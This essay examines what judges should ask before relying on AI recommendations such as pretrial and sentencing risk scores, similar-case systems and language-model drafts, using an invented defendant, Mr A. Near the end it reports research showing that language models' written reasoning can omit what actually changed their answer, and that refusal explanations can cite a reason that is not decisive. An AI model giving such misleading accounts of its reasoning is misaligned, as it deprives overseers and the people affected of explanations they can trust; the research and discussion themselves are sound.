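# What a judge should ask before relying on an AI recommendation in a case

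## What kinds of AI recommendation reach a judge, and what have judges been told to ask?

An AI recommendation is the output of a software system that proposes or plainly implies a particular outcome in a case before a judge, such as release before trial, a prison term, a sum of damages or the dismissal of an appeal. The judge is formally free to reject the recommendation and is responsible for the decision either way, so the judge needs grounds for giving it any weight. Scholars, judicial training bodies and international organisations have recently published lists of questions meant to help judges find those grounds.

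Most of the evidence on how such systems perform comes from their use in assessing criminal defendants in the United States. It is often unclear how far this evidence applies to a family court or a tax tribunal in another country.

### Three kinds of recommendation

Risk scores have the most research behind them. A risk assessment tool uses facts about a person to estimate the chance of a future event, such as re-arrest or missing a court date. Slobogin (2025), in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases*, calls a tool "actuarial" when its designers fix in advance which facts count and how much weight each gets, so that two assessors with the same facts should get the same number. Many of these tools are sums that a clerk could do by hand, but they belong in the same discussion as machine learning because they also give the judge a number, a label and often a suggested decision.

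One example is the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures originally developed it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico's validation study. The tool estimates a defendant's chances of failing to appear in court, of a new arrest and of a new arrest for a violent crime. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by APPR, the project that helps courts adopt the tool, judges consider these estimates along with other information. Slobogin reports six risk groups, whose rates of new arrest before trial run from 9% to 53%. A court can turn the scores into a recommendation by pairing them with the release conditions matrix, a grid that links levels of risk to conditions of release.

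The courts that use such tools are hard to count. Good Morning America reported, in an undated piece, that more than 50 jurisdictions used the Public Safety Assessment. *National Tools*, a survey of American pretrial tools, found locally developed tools in 49 counties across 22 states. These figures give a sense of scale, but neither is a total for 2026, and both concern decisions before trial. Judges also see risk scores at sentencing. The best-known sentencing case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS.

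A similar-case system retrieves past cases that resemble the present one, rather than making a forecast about the person. It may also propose an outcome based on those cases, such as a range of prison terms or an award for a back injury. In 2020, the courts of Sabah and Sarawak in Malaysia began using a program that suggests sentences for drug possession and rape based on earlier decisions. There seems to be no public count of how many courts worldwide have something similar in 2026. The consultation draft of UNESCO's guidelines for courts (2024) lists two related kinds of tool, neither of which proposes a sentence: VICTOR, which helps Brazil's Supreme Court pick out appeals that meet its "general repercussion" requirement, and language-processing tools that predict decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union.

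The newest AI recommendations are text produced by large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can summarise the parties' papers, analyse their arguments or draft a judgment. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) reports that judges in England and Wales have had one such system, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on the judiciary's own platform since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm its use in a reported decision. The judge had used Copilot to summarise the parties' documents but had done all the evaluation personally. We can infer little from this about how often judges use the system. The nearest worldwide figure is from a 2023 UNESCO survey, in which 44% of "judicial operators" already used AI tools for work. That term includes lawyers and prosecutors as well as judges, and the figure is old for this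 technology.

A summary can become a recommendation without anyone intending it. If a summary of a tax case gives the taxpayer's best argument one line and the tax authority's three paragraphs, it implies that the tax authority should win. A judge who asks for "analysis" may well get a conclusion too. The Victorian Law Reform Commission, in *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, proposes that judges in the Australian state of Victoria should not use AI for judicial decision-making but may use it for supportive tasks. That distinction is sensible, but a judge may find it hard to recognise in the middle of a case.

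Which tasks judges might leave to AI also depends on the court. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, held focus groups in 2025 with 12 judges from the United Kingdom, five of them from its Supreme Court. Some of the discussion favoured letting AI set out the facts on appeal, where a lower court has already settled them and reciting them is tedious. For a trial judge, finding the facts is the main part of the job, and one participant put it "very much on the human side of the boundary." Policy in England and Wales relies on the judge to keep control in both trial and appeal courts, yet Sargeant found no evaluation of a deployed UK system that examines whether human oversight works.

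### Inside a recommendation: the case of Mr A

This case and the tool in it are invented. A judge must sentence Mr A, who is 24, for burglary. He has two earlier convictions, the first at 17. His file contains the output of a risk assessment tool that adds 2 points for each of five facts. The tool labels anyone who scores 6 or more "high risk", meaning a high risk of re-arrest for any offence within two years, and recommends custody. Mr A scored 10 at his arrest. He has since found a job and entered drug treatment, and he now scores 6.

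| Fact that adds 2 points | Mr A at arrest | Mr A at sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| First conviction before 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more earlier convictions | 2 | 2 |
| Age under 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Out of work | 2 | 0 |
| Untreated drug use | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** |
| Label (cut-off: 6) | High risk | High risk |
| Recommendation | Custody | Custody |

Between the facts in the left-hand column and the word "custody" lie several steps, and people made choices at every one of them.

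Somebody chose these five facts as the inputs and left out others, such as the value of what Mr A stole or whether he has a settled home. Somebody also decided that each fact is worth the same 2 points. An official then has to apply the definitions, deciding, for example, whether a job that began last week ends "out of work", or whether a missed clinic appointment turns treated drug use back into untreated. Mr A can do something about his job and his treatment but not about the other three facts, and that difference matters a good deal to him.

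The prediction converts points into a chance of re-arrest. The designers chose the event (re-arrest rather than conviction), which offences count (any offence, so shoplifting counts as much as another burglary) and the period. Developers of real tools make similar choices. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* says that earlier pretrial tools with data from several jurisdictions all combined the risk of new crime and the risk of missing court into one raw score. A forgetful defendant and a dangerous one can get the same combined score, though the forgetful one might need only a text-message reminder. The Public Safety Assessment reports the two risks separately.

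The label also depends on the cut-off, the score at which it begins. Totals on Mr A's tool move in steps of two, so a cut-off of six means that any three of the five facts are enough. With a cut-off of eight, his job and his treatment would have kept him out of the high-risk group, and he would not have received the custody recommendation, though nothing about him would be different. Data can show how often people with six points are arrested again, but what rate is too high is a question of policy. Slobogin argues that courts should set the level of risk that justifies intervention where legislators have not.

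The last step, from label to custody, is a rule that somebody wrote. The same label could lead to close supervision or a place on a drug programme without making the prediction any better or worse. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023) tells judges that "AI predicts; it does not conclude." This is easy to forget when a tool's output includes the word "custody".

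Similar-case systems and language models have these parts too, though they are harder to see. In a similar-case system, the inputs are the archive and the features the software uses to match cases. Someone has to decide how alike two cases must be, and whether the system should propose the average of the matches, the middle one or a range. With a language model, the inputs are the judge's instruction and any documents supplied with it, and the model predicts the next piece of text. UNESCO's draft adopts the view that such models combine words by probability "without any reference to meaning", though some researchers would dispute that. Either way, a draft decision dismissing an appeal contains no score for the judge to compare with a threshold and no points table to check for mistakes.

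### The published questions

Five sets of questions bear most directly on a judge deciding whether to rely on an AI recommendation. Hamilton (2020) wrote *Judicial gatekeeping on scientific validity with risk assessment tools* for judges who have a risk score before them at sentencing. Baker and colleagues wrote their guide for the Federal Judicial Center, the education and research agency of the US federal courts, which published it but did not adopt it as policy. Slobogin derives his tests from the Federal Rules of Evidence. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, launched its final guidelines in December 2025. They contain fifteen principles, two more than the 2024 draft (Digital Watch, *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*). *AI Decision-Making and the Courts* (2026), the Australian guide by Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues, is a web document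 that its authors update. UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026) lists the guide's overarching questions.

| List | Audience | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Judges at sentencing | Fitness: is the tool relevant to this case? Accuracy: can it tell reoffenders from others? Reliability: do its results deserve trust in practice? |
| Baker and colleagues | US federal judges | How does AI inform the decision? Does the fact finder understand its strengths, limits and risks? Is it authentic, relevant, reliable, material and lawful? Did a human, an algorithm or both decide, and does the record allow review and appeal? |
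| Slobogin | US criminal courts | Materiality: does the evidence bear on the legal issue and on people like this one? Probative value: is it accurate enough? Helpfulness: does it add to what the judge could work out alone? Prejudice: will its form mislead? |
| UNESCO's final guidelines | Court organisations and individual judges | Principles on, among other things, human oversight, transparency, auditability, information security and responsibility |
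| Bell and colleagues | Judges, tribunal members and administrators | Why use AI, and with what authority? Does the context involve high stakes, vulnerable people, novelty or strong emotion? How will the court test the system? Whom has it consulted? Will public confidence suffer? |

In different words, all five require the system to suit the court's purpose and to work. Hamilton puts these requirements in an order that saves effort. According to the University of Surrey's summary, *AI sentencing tools need to be closely scrutinised, says new study* (2020), a judge who finds the tool unfit or inaccurate need not go on to consider its reliability. If the legal question is whether Mr A is likely to hurt somebody, a tool that predicts arrest for any offence may be unfit for that purpose, however good its predictions are.

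Baker and colleagues add three technical questions: whether the system is "brittle", meaning unable to cope with circumstances it wasn't trained for; how often it gets a wrong result in either direction; and whether it performs in the real world as it did in testing. These are good questions for a risk score but work less well for a draft judgment, which can be wrong in its law, its facts or its emphasis and has no single error rate. The guide dates from 2023 and treats all the AI then in use as narrow, with each system good at one task. That description does not fit a chatbot that can draft an order, assess a witness and translate a letter.

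Slobogin's scheme is the most detailed, and it includes a proposal about wording that a judge could adopt immediately. He would not let an expert say that a defendant will reoffend, or call the risk "high" unless the word is tied to a probability or some identifiable standard. The expert should say that the defendant shares certain characteristics with a group, and that between X and Y per cent of that group commit a given type of offence within a given period if they do not receive certain interventions. The tool's label for Mr A gives the type of offence and the period, but not the percentages or whether they differ for people like him who are in work and in treatment.

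Commentators disagree over who should ask these questions. Baker and colleagues want each judge to be able to answer their four questions in context, and Hamilton also makes the judge the gatekeeper. Slobogin thinks individual judges should not have to do most of the work of assessing accuracy. He argues that defence lawyers with poor clients cannot pay for expert consultants, that cross-examination is a clumsy way to bring out the weaknesses of a statistical study, and that a judge who hears one expert from each side may think half the profession holds a fringe view. He would have an independent body vet each technique for the whole jurisdiction or, failing that, have the court appoint an expert. The judge would still ask the questions specific to the case: whether the defendant has the risk factors that the assessor recorded, whether the assessor scored them properly, and whether anyone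 adjusted the result.

This division of labour seems right given what judges are competent to do. Any judge can find out whether Mr A was 17 at his first conviction and whether he still has the job, but few could audit a validation study between hearings. The division depends, however, on somebody else having vetted the tool. If nobody has, the judge is left with the questions about accuracy and is no better able to answer them.

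Each list also has gaps, most of which follow from its purpose. Hamilton's three tests give no guidance on how much weight a tool should have once it has passed them. Slobogin writes about expert evidence of risk and assumes for the sake of argument that risk is a legitimate ground for punishment, so his tests would need adapting for a proposed award or a machine-written draft. Neither Hamilton's tests nor Slobogin's include Baker and colleagues' question of whether a human made the decision. The Australian questions concern whether a court should have a system and on what terms, so they would help a court that is thinking of buying Mr A's tool more than a judge who has its output in the file.

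UNESCO's guidelines are also aimed mainly at institutions, although they address individual judges too. Under the 2024 draft, courts were not to rely "exclusively" on AI for decisions that may harm people's rights. The final version apparently goes further. According to Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a law firm's summary, automated systems should not exert "decisive influence" over judicial decisions. Suppose Mr A's judge reads the whole file, hears his lawyer, leans towards a community sentence, and then chooses prison because of the label. A rule against exclusive reliance would not prohibit this, even though the tool was decisive, because the judge also considered the file and the lawyer's argument.

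None of the lists directly asks whether the proposed outcome matches what courts have done in comparable cases, which is odd because judges spend so much of their time making that comparison. Lyria Bennett Moses, who co-wrote the Australian guide, raises the opposite worry in UNSW's article, that AI outputs could tie the law too closely to its past. Her example is *Mabo*, in which Australian judges rethought how the law worked in the context of colonial settlement. A system faithful to earlier decisions would have got that case wrong. A judge needs to be able to notice both when a recommendation strays from comparable cases and when it follows them too closely.

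These lists also give the defendant little to insist on. Slobogin's tests come from rules of evidence that American courts often relax or ignore at sentencing. He cites a federal appeals court's view that *Daubert*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision that makes judges check the reliability of scientific evidence, does not apply there. He thinks it should, because *Daubert* was a suit for damages and he sees no reason to demand less of the evidence when a person's liberty is at stake. Until courts agree with him, Mr A's lawyer can ask the judge to consider fitness, accuracy or prejudice, but in many courtrooms the judge may decline.

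## Does the recommendation answer the question the law puts to the judge?

A risk score can be accurate and still have no bearing on the judge's decision. Slobogin says evidence of risk has "legal materiality" only if it concerns the harm specified in the law, over the legally relevant period, and helps the judge decide whether something short of confinement would prevent that harm. He thinks courts often fail to check this.

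### The harm, the period and the alternatives

American statutes name different harms. Death penalty laws that treat dangerousness as a reason for execution require a risk of "acts of violence". Laws for confining sexual predators require a risk of "predatory acts of sexual violence", and many civil commitment laws require a risk of "substantial harm". An expert who testifies only that someone is likely to "reoffend" has not addressed any of these, because reoffending includes nonviolent crimes such as shoplifting.

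A tool that claims to predict violence may not help either, because it may define violence broadly. The developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a twelve-factor tool common in Canada, counted arrests for simple assault and misconduct inside institutions as violence in their original research. COMPAS counts misdemeanour assaults. Slobogin doubts that such acts should justify a serious loss of liberty. A judge may disagree with him, but first needs to check how the tool defines violence.

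A tool can also estimate risk over the wrong period. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide estimates risk over seven and ten years, while federal law normally allows 100 days between arrest and trial. A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial needs the risk over those 100 days. The ten-year figure will overstate it because people have far longer to offend, and the judge cannot correct it by dividing unless offending is spread evenly over the decade.

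A forecast of what will happen if a person goes free without help does not show whether an alternative such as treatment or weekly reporting would be enough. Slobogin thinks most actuarial tools do badly here because they rely on facts that treatment cannot change. Clinicians pay more attention to what can change, but he would want evidence that they judge it reliably.

How high the risk must be is a separate question from whether the evidence is material. Suppose the law requires proof that a person will more likely than not commit a violent act within five years if he isn't imprisoned. An expert who puts the chance of such an act very low has given material evidence, even though it defeats the prosecution's case.

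Many laws are much vaguer than this, and Slobogin blames legislatures and courts for failing to define the risks that justify confinement. If a statute says only "danger to the public", the judge should decide which harm and which period count before looking at the score. Otherwise the judge will in effect adopt the developer's definitions, which the developer may have chosen because arrest data were easy to get.

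### From a prediction to a proposed outcome

The Public Safety Assessment shows how a prediction becomes a recommendation. According to the *PSA Scoring App*, the software that automates the assessment, the tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and may add a flag for violence. The recommendation comes from a release conditions matrix. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local group, which usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police, draws a grid with one score along each side and writes a level of release in every box. The group then lists the conditions for each level, such as reminders of court dates or monthly check-ins.

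The grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has five levels. A defendant with the top score for missing court is always placed on level 5. A defendant with a middling score for missing court and a high score for a new arrest can be placed there too. The tool's designers scored these two risks separately, but the grid combines them. A judge who sees only "level 5" cannot tell which risk the conditions are meant to reduce.

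Local groups and national bodies also disagree about what a matrix may propose, and data on re-arrest could not settle the disagreement. APPR (2022) advises that a matrix should never include detention or money bail. It reasons that the law determines who may be detained, after a hearing, and that a judge should turn to the matrix only after deciding on release. A county policy published by California Courts (2024) takes the same position on a different tool. But a sample matrix from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Department of Justice, includes a presumption of detention for violent felony charges.

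APPR prefers to call the contents of the matrix "presumptive conditions" rather than "recommendations", because the judge may know things that the scores leave out, such as the charge or who is in danger. A person accused of a first-degree violent offence who has no record will score very low, so many places tell judges to consider stricter conditions whatever the score. For a man charged with domestic violence, the scores give only the general likelihood of any new offence or any violent one, while the judge may be worried about one particular woman.

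The conditions also need evidence. APPR's guide reports that reminders raise court appearance by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, but that studies have generally not found that monitoring reduces arrests. One study found a benefit for people monitored for 180 days or more, but this is of little use to a judge who doesn't know how long the case will last. If a matrix recommends monthly check-ins for someone with a high score for new arrests, the check-ins may not reduce that risk even if the prediction is sound.

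Whoever sets the cut-off at which a recommendation changes has chosen which mistakes to accept. *Preventive Justice* (Slobogin, 2021) describes one of Virginia's sentencing tools, for people convicted of fraud, which recommends prison above 30 points and otherwise suggests that the judge consider an alternative. Some invented figures for Mr A's tool make the choice easier to see. Suppose that 100 people score 6, 100 score 8 and 100 score 10, and that if all of them stayed in the community, police would arrest 40 of the first group, 55 of the second and 70 of the third within two years.

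| Cut-off | Custody recommended | Of these, would not have been arrested | Released and arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 | 135 | 0 |
| 8 | 200 | 75 | 40 |

Raising the cut-off from 6 to 8 spares 60 people needless custody, but 40 people are arrested again. Whether the change is worth making depends on what those arrests are for and how harmful custody is.

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission faced the same trade-off when it developed its own tool. *Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) reports that the commission asked how many false positives (people wrongly predicted to be arrested) equal one false negative (a person wrongly predicted not to be). The commission described the harm of a false positive as possible prison overcrowding, and Collins objects that this leaves out what prison does to the person who didn't need to be there. She adds that nobody can identify these people afterwards,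 whereas a released defendant who commits a crime is easy to find and the judge may get the blame. This gives both designers and judges a reason to set a low threshold for classifying someone as high risk.

### Should risk decide punishment at all?

Before trial, the judge's job is largely to manage risk, but at sentencing it is wider. The judge may ask what the offender deserves, what would deter him or others, what would reform him, and whether the public needs protection from him in the meantime. Mercy may also be warranted if, say, he is gravely ill. A risk score bears mainly on protection and reform, and a high score can favour prison to protect the public but more treatment to reform the offender.

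Collins argues that using these tools to set a sentence is "off-label", a term she borrows from prescribing drugs for conditions they were not approved to treat. Apart from Virginia's, the American tools she surveys came from corrections departments, which use them to assign supervision and treatment after sentencing. In that setting, a high score should bring more help. A probation officer who relies on a mistaken high score may make someone attend classes he doesn't need but cannot send him to prison for it, whereas a sentencing judge can.

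She accepts that off-label use isn't wrong in itself, since it often works well in medicine, but objects that here it widens the grounds for prison. Most of the tools predict offences of any severity, and some predict only arrests, so a person rated "risky" may not be dangerous. A man likely to be caught stealing again could get a longer sentence in the name of public safety, though few people would think preventing a theft justifies the extra time in prison.

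The usual reply is that judges predict risk anyway, and do it less well than statistical tools. Slobogin cites a 2006 review of 41 studies in which statistical methods beat clinicians' judgment and would correctly identify 90 more violent people in every 1,000 predictions. Collins relies on a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in which people answering an online survey predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Slobogin answers that the participants saw only a few well-chosen facts and learned after each guess whether they were right, feedback that judges almost never get. In a follow-up study, people without that feedback did much worse than the tool.

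Slobogin seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but it settles less than it appears to. A tool can predict any new arrest better than judges do and still be useless for predicting serious violence. Skill at prediction also doesn't show that a prediction should determine how long someone is locked up. The philosopher Andrew von Hirsch objected that people should not be punished for a wrongful choice that others predicted but they have not made.

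Slobogin would keep blame and risk separate. What the offender deserves would set a range of sentences, and risk would affect only how much of that range he serves. He would be released at the bottom of the range unless a validated tool showed a high risk of violent crime. Mixing the two is a problem because the same fact can reduce blame and raise risk. Mr A's youth may make him less to blame for the burglary, yet it adds 2 points to his risk score.

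He also argues that risk factors are evidence of a future choice, much as being married to the victim can be evidence in a murder trial without being blameworthy. The comparison is imperfect, because evidence at a trial concerns whether something happened, while a risk tool predicts a choice the defendant has not yet made and may never make. Slobogin probably won't change the mind of anyone who finds von Hirsch persuasive. But the disagreement matters less than it might seem for a judge whose law already permits sentencing on risk, because both Collins and Slobogin would object to prison based only on a high chance of arrest for an offence of any kind.

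### What the Indiana court allowed

In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court tried to distinguish proper from improper uses of a score. Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. He scored 41, in the "High Risk/Needs" category, on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a tool that combines facts such as criminal history with a probation officer's ratings of things like attitudes and companions. The trial judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

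The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use a score. A score is not an aggravating circumstance, which would support a longer sentence, or a mitigating one, and judges should not use it to determine the total length of a sentence. They may use it to decide whether to suspend all or part of a sentence, how to design probation and which treatment to order. The court's main reasons were that a probation officer's ratings may not match what the judge finds on the evidence, and that the tool's manual warns it was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

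The limit protects the prosecution too. According to *J.S. v. State* (2010), a case summary from the Indiana Office of Court Services, a man wanted his relatively low score to count in his favour, and the same court answered him that day with the rule from *Malenchik*.

The rule is clear but hard to enforce. Malenchik's judge either called the risk of reoffending "quite high according to the LSIR" or said that the risk was quite high and that, according to the LSI-R, there were things to work on. The transcript lacked the punctuation to show which. The Supreme Court noted the ambiguity and relied on the judge's other reasons, including Malenchik's record and his dishonesty.

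Collins argues persuasively against the distinction that supporters of such rules draw between the severity of a sentence and where or how an offender serves it. A judge who refuses to suspend a sentence because of a high score sends someone to prison because of that score, and most defendants would call that a more severe sentence. In *State v. Loomis*, the trial judge cited the COMPAS score when ruling out probation.

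### Mr A's score and the statutory test

Suppose the law in Mr A's court allows custody for public protection only where there is a substantial risk of serious violence. The tool used in his case predicts arrest for any offence, so its "high risk" label doesn't show whether he poses that risk, and wouldn't even if the tool were more accurate. In the invented figures above, 40 of the 100 people with his score would be arrested again, but all 40 arrests might be for theft, or several might be for stabbings.

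The tool would be more useful to a defendant with a very low score. If only 3 in 100 people like him are arrested for anything, then no more than 3 in 100 are arrested for serious violence. But a high figure for all offences does not show that the figure for serious violence is also high, so the tool can help to rule out the risk that the law names but cannot establish it.

Mr A's judge could ask the probation service how many people with 6 points were later arrested for serious violence, and how many of those were under supervision at the time. If nobody knows, the recommendation of custody deserves no weight on the question of protection. The judge might still decide that the burglary deserves prison, but would have to justify the sentence by the burglary itself. The details behind the score could also help in planning a community sentence, since they show that it matters for Mr A to keep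 his job and stay in treatment.

Other systems can also fail to answer the statutory question. If a similar-case system proposes 18 months because that is typical for burglary, that figure may combine sentences judges passed to protect the public with those they passed as deserved punishment. A language model asked whether Mr A "should go to prison" may discuss his chances of reoffending at length without mentioning serious violence, unless the judge included the legal test in the instruction.

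## What is the system's rationale, and is the stated explanation the real one?

Once a recommendation addresses the right legal question, the judge will want to know why the system proposed that outcome. The answer can be the rule that produced the output, such as a points table with a cut-off. It can also be a post hoc explanation, which a person or another program produces afterwards and which may not match the rule, or a legal argument for the outcome, like one an advocate would make.

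Mr A's file could contain all of these. "Three facts at 2 points each, and custody from 6 points" is the rule. "The tool rated him high risk mainly because of his record" is a post hoc explanation, perhaps from a probation officer. "Two earlier convictions did not deter him, so only custody will" is a legal argument. The tool has no input for deterrence, so the legal argument can't have produced the output, though it might still be a good argument.

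The rule the system applied lets the judge check the calculation and see what would have changed the result. A post hoc explanation can partly serve the same purpose, but only if it matches the rule. The judge can test a legal argument against the law and the evidence, whoever or whatever wrote it, but the argument won't show how the system works. The danger is that a persuasive argument will lead the judge to trust the system more.

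### Scores that a clerk can check

For an additive score like Mr A's, the rule is a sufficient explanation. His early first conviction, his two earlier convictions and his age give him 6 points, which is the cut-off for recommending custody. He has no points to spare, so the recommendation depends on all three facts, but only his age will change by itself. At 25 he would score 4, and the system would no longer recommend custody. If he turns 25 next month, a short adjournment would reverse the recommendation, even though nothing else about him or the burglary had changed.

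The arithmetic also shows that a true explanation can still mislead. At his arrest, Mr A had 10 points. Being out of work did contribute to his label, but finding a job would only have brought him down to 8. The label would have changed only if three of the five facts no longer applied. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models' explanations of refused requests, where fixing the cited reason changes nothing because other independent reasons still support the refusal. A judge told that a score is high "because of" one fact should ask whether the label would change without it.

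The Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool described earlier, is nearly as easy to check. It has nine factors with published whole-number weights, so a defence lawyer can recalculate a score by hand. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), the weights appear to be rounded odds ratios from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of the outcome are twice as high when that factor is present. The model multiplies the odds ratios of separate factors, whereas the tool adds its points, so the score simplifies the statistics behind it. This simplification may be harmless, but critics can point it out only because the weights are published.

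COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case, is much harder to examine. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that it draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire. The software combines these into subscales, such as "history of violence", and adds the subscales to two age variables to get a raw score. The company's documentation gives the formula for the violence score but prints the letter "w" in place of every weight, so a reader can tell that age lowers the score and a history of violence raises it, but not by how much.

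Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula from the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They looked at defendants with no known criminal history before their current arrest. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so their scores should depend on age alone. If COMPAS treated age as its documentation says, those scores would fall in a straight line as age rises. Instead, each extra year appears to lower the raw score for general reoffending by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

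After subtracting this age effect, they tried to predict what was left of the score from criminal history and mostly failed. The general score's link to past crimes looked surprisingly weak. They also found people with long or serious criminal records who had the lowest possible score. This might reflect data errors or something in the formula that nobody outside the company can see.

The researchers acknowledge that these are inferences. They lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on drug use, and the criminal records they used may have differed from those the sheriff's office used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a different reconstruction, by Dressel and Farid, that suggests a roughly linear formula, which is hard to reconcile with the bend. Outside experts have therefore disagreed about something as basic as how the tool treats age. A judge hearing a case can't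 settle that disagreement, and only the company can confirm who is right.

Secrecy also hampers the tool's critics. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants even after allowing for age and criminal history, but its regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. Rudin and colleagues think that this assumption, and therefore this part of ProPublica's argument, was wrong. If the formula had been published, ProPublica could have checked how COMPAS used age instead of making an assumption.

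Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after his COMPAS score was miscalculated. He found the error in the inputs but could not show that it had changed the score, because he did not know how much the input counted towards it. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists the difficulty of confirming that a score rests on correct inputs among the main problems with secret tools. With Mr A's tool, a person could make the same argument in a minute by crossing out the wrong fact, subtracting 2 and comparing the total with 6.

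Publishing a system's code would not be enough to solve the problem, and may not be necessary. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, an opinion column by computer scientists in Communications of the ACM, asks for a description of the system's logic that the judge and the defendant can both understand, along with independent tests of whether it performs as its developers claim. It adds that the public might also demand to know why the developers chose those factors and weights. Mr A's points table doesn't explain this. It shows that being under 25 counts for 2 points, but not why it should count as much as two earlier convictions.

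### Explanations added to a complex model

Some systems use a rule that nobody could follow even if the developer published it, because it consists of millions of numbers or hundreds of branching decisions. For these systems, developers add software that explains individual outputs. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output, such as "he would have been medium risk with one fewer conviction". There are usually many such changes, and the software has to pick one.

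Two sound methods of attribution can disagree about the same person. Suppose a more complex tool had assessed Mr A at his arrest. It starts everyone at a 20% risk and adds 10 percentage points for anyone under 25. It adds 30 more for anyone who is out of work, has untreated drug use, or both. Mr A was under 25 and out of work, and had untreated drug use, so the tool put his risk at 60%.

One method removes a single fact from his file and records how far the risk falls. Another starts from a file with none of the three facts, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages each fact's contribution.

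| Fact | Fall when removed (percentage points) | Average contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Out of work | 0 | 15 |
| Untreated drug use | 0 | 15 |

His age is the only fact that matters under the first method and the least important under the second. Neither result is a mistake. Under the first method, removing his unemployment changes nothing because his drug use is enough to trigger the extra 30 points. The second method uses an average, which divides those points between the two facts. If an expert tells the court that age "drove" the score, the judge should ask which method the expert used and whether another method would rank the facts in the same order.

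An explanation can also match the system well but make poor legal sense. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques to pick out the passages behind each prediction. The techniques scored well on tests of whether the model's confidence held when it was given only those passages and fell when they were removed. But when a legal expert reviewed ten cases, the passages differed substantially from the reasons lawyers would give.

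Ten cases is a small sample, and different experts might have been more forgiving. Still, the result is a useful warning about the word "faithful", which researchers apply to an explanation that reflects how a system reached its output. If the system's reason was bad, a judge can see from a faithful explanation that the output should be distrusted, whereas an unfaithful explanation is worse because it may sound excellent and hide the bad reason.

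Cynthia Rudin, who led the COMPAS study, argues that courts and others who make high-stakes decisions should avoid this problem by using only models that people can interpret directly. She reasons, in part, that an explanation matching a complex model for every defendant would itself be a usable model, so a court could discard the original. An explanation that doesn't match for every defendant is wrong about at least one of them, and the judge can't tell whether Mr A is among those it gets wrong.

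Rudin and colleagues also make practical arguments for simple models. They cite research on several datasets, including Broward County's, in which simple models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as complex ones did. Some of these simple models are short enough for a judge to memorise, and errors are easier to find in a short form than in a long questionnaire. Since academics will build such models for free, courts don't need to accept secrecy to get a company to develop one.

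One objection to simple models is that they may be less accurate. For criminal risk scores, this objection looks weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning beats older methods, and suggest that the inputs, usually a few facts such as age, record and employment, give it too little information. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use for criminal risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The objection is much stronger for software that handles text. No existing points table can read and summarise two skeleton arguments, so a court that insists on an interpretable model for that task will probably have to do without the software.

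Namazov and colleagues mention another reply, Esposito's argument that decisions need explaining rather than the machine's internal processes. People accept a judge's decision without examining the judge's brain. But a judge who gives reasons is expected to apply them in the next case too, and an appeal court can enforce that. A program's explanation offers no such assurance unless someone checks that its other outputs follow the same reasons. For a score that affects someone's liberty, Rudin's position seems better, because a simpler tool is available and appears to lose little.

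### What language models leave out of their reasons

With a language model, the rule, the explanation and the legal argument are especially easy to confuse, because the model writes both its recommendation and its reasons in the same confident prose. The rule is a vast calculation that selects each next piece of text, including the text of the reasons.

A model will also argue for either side. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed and had four models each write five arguments for each party from each of two versions of the case summary, for a total of 1,200 arguments. A judge who receives a good machine-written argument for dismissing an appeal could probably have got an equally fluent one for allowing it.

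Many newer models write out step-by-step working, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether it is one. They usually ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, and select the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases the hint evidently changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

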